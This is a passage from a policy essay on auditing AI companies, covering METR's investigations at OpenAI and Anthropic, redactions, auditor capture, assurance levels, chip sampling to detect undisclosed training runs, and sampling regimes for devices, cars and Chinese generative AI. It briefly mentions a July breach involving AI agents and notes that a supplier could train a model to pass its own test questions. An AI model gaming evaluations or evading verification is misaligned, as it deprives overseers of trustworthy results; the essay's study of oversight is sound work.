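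OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the attack, so the investigators could not query it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It limited the public version to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text.

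The most worrying limit may be that an auditor who enters only by invitation has a reason to be tactful, even when nobody pays it, and no redaction notice can show the effect. METR wrote that it was aware its report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this risk affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

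METR's work at Anthropic lasted longer and focused on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they held about 15 interviews and examined computing records, staff numbers and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, although a speed-up of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The estimate on Anthropic's main benchmark index was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

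METR also checked Anthropic's August risk report, which shows what an auditor can learn from a single claim. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

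The public sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An auditor with only the public text could not have found this, and one who only checked whether each sentence was literally true might have missed it too. Auditors should therefore also check whether a claim represents the evidence fairly.

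METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the same section of the February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey. Both reviews needed only someone who could compare a conclusion with the evidence behind it and publish the result, not a large sample.

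Readers cannot repeat that comparison because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

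Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could be dangerous. But that reason only justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, not from a public authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A law requiring developers to send a regulator an unredacted copy would be simpler.

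### Who selects, redacts and publishes

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. In November OpenAI agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

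| Arrangement | Who selects the material | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the July breach | OpenAI supplied it; investigators could ask for more | OpenAI | METR |
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic supplied its internal report | Anthropic | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
| METR's assessment of research acceleration | METR asked; Anthropic could refuse | Anthropic | METR |
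| Anthropic's embedded METR team | METR, with employee-like access | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR, with no Anthropic veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | Assessors, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| American bank examiners | Examiners | Not the bank | The government, which keeps most findings confidential |

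The new terms are better than those described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Those reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Without the veto, an auditor can publish an unwelcome conclusion. But the acceleration assessment shows that a company can still remove most of the support for that conclusion.

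None of these arrangements guarantees that an auditor can draw its own random sample. Employee-like access should make that possible, but a right to browse does not by itself give the auditor a complete list of model versions or agent runs. The agreements also depend on the companies' consent, and a company can presumably end them when they become inconvenient, unless a law such as the one in Illinois requires the audit.

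### What happened to bank examiners

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot redact the examiners' findings or decline a request because the answer is commercially sensitive. In return, the public sees very little of what the examiners find. The AI arrangements make more public but allow less access. A public inspector for AI could have full access and a duty to publish its conclusions.

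Supervisors who work inside a company risk capture, meaning they come to see things as the company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and hesitated to raise concerns, and one interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. Because the interviews were at one institution, they show that capture can happen but not how often it does.

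The statistical evidence is less simple. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a preset schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This seemed to be because state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

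Close supervision can also reduce risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. Removing examiners from banks to prevent capture could therefore do more harm than good.

Alternating between auditors looks like the most useful idea to borrow, provided each auditor rechecks some of its predecessor's findings. With so few developers, though, a large difference between two auditors' findings could not prove that either was biased.

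Job offers to auditors are also worth watching, although the banking study did not find that they explained leniency. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a role there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work, which is a sensible minimum when the same few companies want to hire most of the qualified auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

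Readers need some way to tell a brief visit from a deep inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor has some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides.
- Level 2 covers more of the company and gives the auditor deeper access, so she can check more of what she is told.
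- Level 3 requires enough access and continuing scrutiny to give high confidence that the company is not hiding serious problems.
- Level 4 is continuous verification designed to withstand determined deception. It should be strong enough for rival states to rely on in a treaty.

They recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels need methods that are not yet practical.

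On this scale, the six-day investigation at OpenAI was probably level 1, despite the unusual number of transcripts. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came closer to level 2, although the company could refuse requests. Because the levels describe only the strength of the audit, and a level 2 audit can find a dangerous failure, a regulator should not let a company advertise its level as a safety grade.

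### Sampling chips to verify a training run

The methods described so far work only if the company discloses that a model exists. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal to check for undisclosed models by sampling the chips used for training. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips and try to match each trace to a recorded run. To confirm that the record was genuine, they could repeat a short part of the training and compare the results.

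If a developer with 100,000 chips used 2,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors would need to check only about 150 chips at random for a 95% chance of detecting it, assuming that each chip kept a usable trace of the run. They would also need a list of all the chips, so Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards. Without that tracking, a developer could avoid detection by using an undeclared data centre, just as a state can avoid the sampling of declared nuclear material by using an undeclared site.

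Later work has developed parts of the idea. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways for a developer to prove which data it had used to train a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or properly tested.

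For now, outsiders mostly use a developer's own computing records. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the figures came from Anthropic. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

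## How do existing regimes combine self-certification with sampling?

Existing regimes usually require the supplier to declare that every product complies, and have someone else test a small share of the products. They differ most in who chooses the products to test. In the United States, the companies that certify radio devices also choose which ones to retest, while in Europe a public authority chooses which cars to test.

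### Breast implants and unannounced audits

In the EU, the maker of a simple medical device, such as a walking frame, certifies it alone. The maker of a riskier device also signs a declaration, but needs a certificate from a notified body, which the maker chooses and pays. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease usually counts as riskier, so these rules already cover many AI products.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) evaded detection under this system for about nine years. Its documents named an approved medical gel, but most of its silicone breast implants contained a cheaper industrial one. Its notified body, part of the German group TÜV Rheinland, made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. The auditors did not test implants or look at purchase records.

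AFSSAPS, the French health products agency, gives its own account in *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*. Its inspectors found many discrepancies in June 2001, accepted PIP's answers and did not return until March 2010. The notified body did not send the agency its annual reports. Doctors reported 8 problems with PIP implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. The rising number of reports, that surgeon's warnings and a tip-off led to the inspection that exposed the fraud.

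Between March 2010 and December 2011 the agency received 11 times as many reports of problems as in the previous nine years, and many of them concerned ruptures from 2008 or 2009. Surgeons had seen these failures at the time but reported them only once the scandal was public. A regulator that waits for incident reports about AI systems could also learn of failures late.

AFSSAPS doubted that even a surprise inspection would have caught such an elaborate fraud. The agency had an interest in thinking so, since it had made no inspections for almost nine years. But the 2010 inspectors had a tip-off, and a surprise visit that only reviewed documents might well have failed. The agency's recommendation to compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes, and to check what it pays for those materials, was better.

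The courts disagreed about how much the notified body should have done. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might be faulty. The Paris Court of Appeal later rejected many women's claims against TÜV Rheinland but held it liable towards some others, as its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* acknowledges.

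By 2013, 16,426 women had had PIP breast implants removed, according to AFP's *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013). That September, the European Commission recommended in its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least every third year, with two auditors for at least a day. They should take a device from the production line, trace its materials and test it if necessary. Notified bodies that assess individual products should also sample at least three types of device, or one type in every hundred if the manufacturer makes more than 99 types.

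For medium-risk devices, the notified body also reads a representative sample of the technical files, and must cover every category of device within the life of the certificate, which is at most five years. The manufacturer pays for all this. Its contract must let auditors in at any time, and if they need a visa, the manufacturer must supply an invitation with the date left blank.

The recommendation was not binding. The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, made surprise visits compulsory, but only once every five years. If a company cheats for one year, a randomly timed visit has a 20% chance of falling in that year, compared with 33% under the 2013 schedule.

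Surprise inspections should be easier for software, because an auditor can sample the version customers are using that day. The nearest equivalent of the silicone invoices in the PIP breast implant case is the computing log, which records how many bias tests the company actually ran.

### Radio equipment in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets suppliers certify many devices that are not meant to transmit, such as computer monitors, with their own declaration of conformity. Phones, Wi-Fi routers and most other transmitters need a certificate from a private certification body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. The applicant signs a statement that everything in the application is true to the best of its knowledge.

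The certification bodies must then retest a share of the devices they have approved. The rate used to be 2%, according to Interference Technology's *FCC Issues Requirements for TCB Post Market Surveillance*. It is now 5% a year for most devices and 1% for radiation exposure tests, according to Tannahill's *KDB 610077 Market Surveillance Overview* (2022). Reading the label and manual doesn't count as a retest, and the tests should cover the requirements the device is most likely to fail.

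The certification body picks the devices itself. It can buy one in a shop, ask the manufacturer for a voucher for one, or ask the manufacturer to send one. The last option gives a dishonest manufacturer a chance to send a unit chosen to pass. If the device fails, the certification body must tell the FCC immediately and report within 30 days on what it has done. The FCC can block new approvals for a manufacturer that refuses to supply a sample.

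In 2022 there were 39,701 authorisations, so the 5% rule implied about 2,000 tests. Tennakoon's *TCB Surveillance* (2023) reports that nine of the 41 certification bodies missed the deadline and that some had miscounted their own approvals. The FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024) reports that a year later only one of 39 was late and many tested more than 5%. Neither summary gives an overall failure rate for the devices, which a buyer would want to know.

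Tennakoon also describes how the FCC checked manufacturers' explanations for missing labels. Some manufacturers whose sample lacked the required label replied that only that one unit was affected. The FCC then bought the same products itself, found no label on those either, and blocked the manufacturers from getting new approvals.

The main weakness is that most retests take place in the laboratory that tested the device for certification, according to the FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026), so laboratories are mostly checking their own work. The FCC asks whether some retests should move to a different laboratory. It also asks whether testers should run devices "out of the box" instead of relying on the manufacturer's special test mode. That is a sensible question, because Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to lower their emissions when they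 detected a test.

The FCC (2026) has ordered a confidential channel for reporting violations and new procedures that will make significant failures public. It also pointed out that an applicant can break its rules by making an inaccurate statement in an application without a reasonable basis, even with no intent to deceive. That makes a signature much more useful to an enforcer, who doesn't have to prove that the manager who signed meant to deceive.

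The 5% rule covers only certified devices. The FCC can also request samples of self-declared devices, under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, but no certification body has to test a quota of them. Self-declared devices, which get the least checking before sale, therefore also get the least systematic checking afterwards.

### European cars since the 2018 reform

In the EU, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the manufacturer then certifies that every vehicle it builds matches the approved type. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the EU began requiring checks on vehicles already on the market.

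*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) requires each member state to run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, with a minimum of five. In states that run more than five, at least a fifth must be full emissions tests. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must therefore run at least 70 tests, including at least 14 full emissions tests. These tests cover a tiny share of the vehicles, but one test can reveal a design fault shared by every car of the same type, just as a test of one software version covers all its copies.

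The authority chooses the vehicles, taking account of risk and complaints, and can demand access to software and algorithms. The European Commission can run its own tests and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. The maximum fine for 10,000 faulty cars is therefore €300 million. Unlike the AI Act's caps for small firms, this maximum grows with the harm.

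The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that in the Commission's 2023 tests, no vehicle failed the standard laboratory and road tests and one failed on durability. Some cars still polluted heavily under high engine load or at high altitude. The researchers traced this to emission-control settings that national authorities had checked and, in principle, approved. A sampling audit can only check whether a product follows the rule, so if the authority has approved a lenient exception, every car in the sample passes.

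Sweden's approval authority runs a separate set of checks on cars in use. *In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (Lindell, 2025) lists 55 tested vehicles, one of which exceeded a limit. The authority then tested a fourth car from the same family and passed the whole family. An extra test after a bad result protects a manufacturer from being failed over one faulty or badly maintained car.

National oversight of carmakers' tests varies widely. In 2020 and 2021, German officials witnessed 79 of the tests carmakers ran, Italian officials two and Dutch officials none, according to EU auditors' findings reported in The European Business Review. Member states had to tell the Commission by September 2025 how they were applying the law, but only three had done so when the journalist Teffer (2026) asked for the replies. The reform also still lets carmakers pay the test laboratories directly, because governments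 rejected a proposal to end the practice, according to the campaign group T&E's *EU countries strengthen car approval system to prevent another dieselgate*.

### Chinese rules for generative AI

China's is the only one of these regimes written for AI models. A company that offers the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document in February 2024 explaining how to do this, and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

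The 2024 document requires the company, or an assessor it hires, to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Software must check at least another 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. The company must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

In another test, the company draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

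These numbers make a company's claims specific enough for an inspector to disprove, which the AI Act does not yet do. But they are less strict than they look. A sample of 4,000 estimates the share of bad data to within about half a percentage point, but if that share is 3% of a billion documents, the model has still trained on 30 million bad ones. The company also writes the question bank, so it can train the model to do well on those questions.

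Officials partly make up for this by testing the model with their own questions before they register the service. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. Many of the forbidden answers are political, so a model can fail for saying something true. Fixed samples and pass marks would work equally well in tests for discrimination or dangerous instructions.

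| Regime | What the supplier vouches for | Share checked | Who draws the sample | Advance notice | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices above the lowest risk | The device meets the law | Files from every category over the certificate's life, plus some products | Notified body | Yearly audits announced, one in five years not | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
| US certified radio devices | The application is true | 5% a year | Certification body | Yes, if the manufacturer sends the sample | Report within 30 days, possible block on approvals |
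| EU vehicles | Each vehicle matches the approved type | One test per 40,000 new registrations | Public authority | Not needed for cars already in use | Correction, recall, fines per vehicle |
| Chinese generative AI | Its own assessment | At least 4,000 training items and 1,000 answers | Supplier, then officials with their own questions | Yes | No registration until the service passes |

### A regime for 2,000 AI systems

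A regulator could combine the better parts of these regimes. It would start with a register that lists every high-risk system, the model it runs on and any exemption the supplier claims.

Each supplier would sign a declaration that includes figures. The declaration for the hiring tool might state that version 3.2 shortlisted women at 87% of the rate for men in a test on 4,000 applications, that this was one of five tests, and where the logs are. The regulator would prescribe the minimum sample and the method of measurement, as China does. A supplier would commit a violation if it declared an inaccurate figure without a reasonable basis, whether or not it meant to deceive.

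Each year the regulator would audit 100 systems: 70 high-risk systems and 30 drawn at random from the whole register. It would assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on all suppliers. Auditors would arrive unannounced or obtain the product as a customer would. A different team would recheck a random fifth of the audits using its own test data.

If an auditor measures 72% where the supplier declared 87%, a second auditor repeats the test before anyone issues a fine, as the Swedes did with the fourth car. If the second test confirms the result, the supplier has 30 days to correct the tool and the regulator publishes the finding. The supplier's other products, and other tools built on the same model, go to the top of next year's list. A supplier that refuses access can't register anything new.

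### What it would cost

The cost depends on several assumptions, all of them illustrative:

- An audit takes one person two months, and a month of work costs €10,000 with overheads.
- Checking a declaration takes half a day.
- A back-check takes half as long as an audit.
- Each violation found takes two further months, to confirm it and retest the corrected product.
- Five people run the register and the draws, do the legal work and look for unregistered products.

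As before, 200 of the 2,000 systems break the rules, and 80 of those are among the 200 with the highest risk scores. An audit of a violating system detects the violation 80% of the time, and audits never flag a compliant supplier. The 100 audits find about 25 violators.

The audits cost €2 million, the back-checks €200,000, the declarations €500,000, the follow-up €500,000 and the five permanent staff €600,000. The total is €3.8 million a year, or €1,900 per system. The work takes about 32 people, close to the 33 specialist posts that Germany's bill allowed its main AI regulator.

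| Change to one assumption | Total cost | Violators found | Cost per violator found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €3.8 million | 25 | €150,000 |
| An audit takes four months | €6.0 million | 25 | €240,000 |
| Audits detect 40% of violations | €3.5 million | 12 | €290,000 |
| The risk score is no better than chance | €3.5 million | 8 | €430,000 |
| Back-checks cover 40% of audits | €4.0 million | 25 | €160,000 |
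| Checking a declaration takes a full day | €4.3 million | 25 | €170,000 |

The budget depends most on how long each audit takes. The quality of the risk score has the largest effect on what that money achieves, which is another reason to start with an equal split between targeted and random audits until the results have tested the score. Doubling the number of back-checks adds only 5% to the total cost.

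Auditing all 2,000 systems every year, with the same back-checks and follow-up, would cost about €48 million, take about 400 people, and find 160 violators at about €300,000 each. The sampling regime is therefore cheaper per violator only if its risk score is reasonably good. It also leaves about 175 of the 200 violators on the market in its first year.

Low-scoring suppliers have only a 1.5% chance of an audit each year. Raising that to 10% would take 170 more random audits and roughly double the budget.

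### Burdens, secrets, standards and staff

The burden on small firms depends largely on who pays. Medical device companies pay for their own surprise audits, which is hard on small ones. Under the levy, a small supplier pays €1,900 whether or not it is selected. If it is selected, the audit might take up a month of staff time, worth another €10,000. American radio rules make allowances for devices made in runs of ten or fewer, and an AI regulator could similarly relax its requirements for products with very few users.

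Regimes that inspect trade secrets generally grant access and restrict how inspectors may use what they learn. The European vehicle law gives authorities the software and requires them to keep it confidential. The FCC is more concerned about laboratories, which see new products before anyone else does. It will review applications for certain new technologies faster if the testing laboratory is in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement. The problem is smaller for most hiring tools, because a bias audit needs little inside access.

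The lack of standards for AI is a more serious obstacle. Radio and vehicle regulators have had numerical limits for decades. China's authorities wrote limits for AI quickly, but their pass marks, such as 90%, look fairly arbitrary. Under the EU's device rules, the auditor tests the product using the manufacturer's own documented procedure, once the notified body has validated that procedure. An AI regulator could start in a similar way, by requiring each supplier to state a figure and show how it measured it. The regulator could then check whether the declaration is true before anyone has agreed on what the figure should be.

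The shortage of auditors worries industry too. The FCC stopped recognising 21 laboratories within several months. TIA (2025), a telecommunications trade association, had warned that excluding laboratories would lengthen queues at the others and delay new products. Another trade group, CTA (2025), objected that making third parties double-check the certification bodies would add cost without improving surveillance. The added cost is small in the design above, and the FCC found missing labels when it bought products itself, which suggests that a second check can be worthwhile.

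European vehicle law lets one country's authority run tests for another. Small states could do the same for AI, since a country with 50 registered systems doesn't need a full-time team of specialists. In China, suppliers' own staff do most of the work, which solves the staffing problem, but officials still have to find out whether suppliers sampled honestly. An AI regulator that conducts 100 audits a year could at least reserve its few good auditors for cases where the supplier has already committed to a number.
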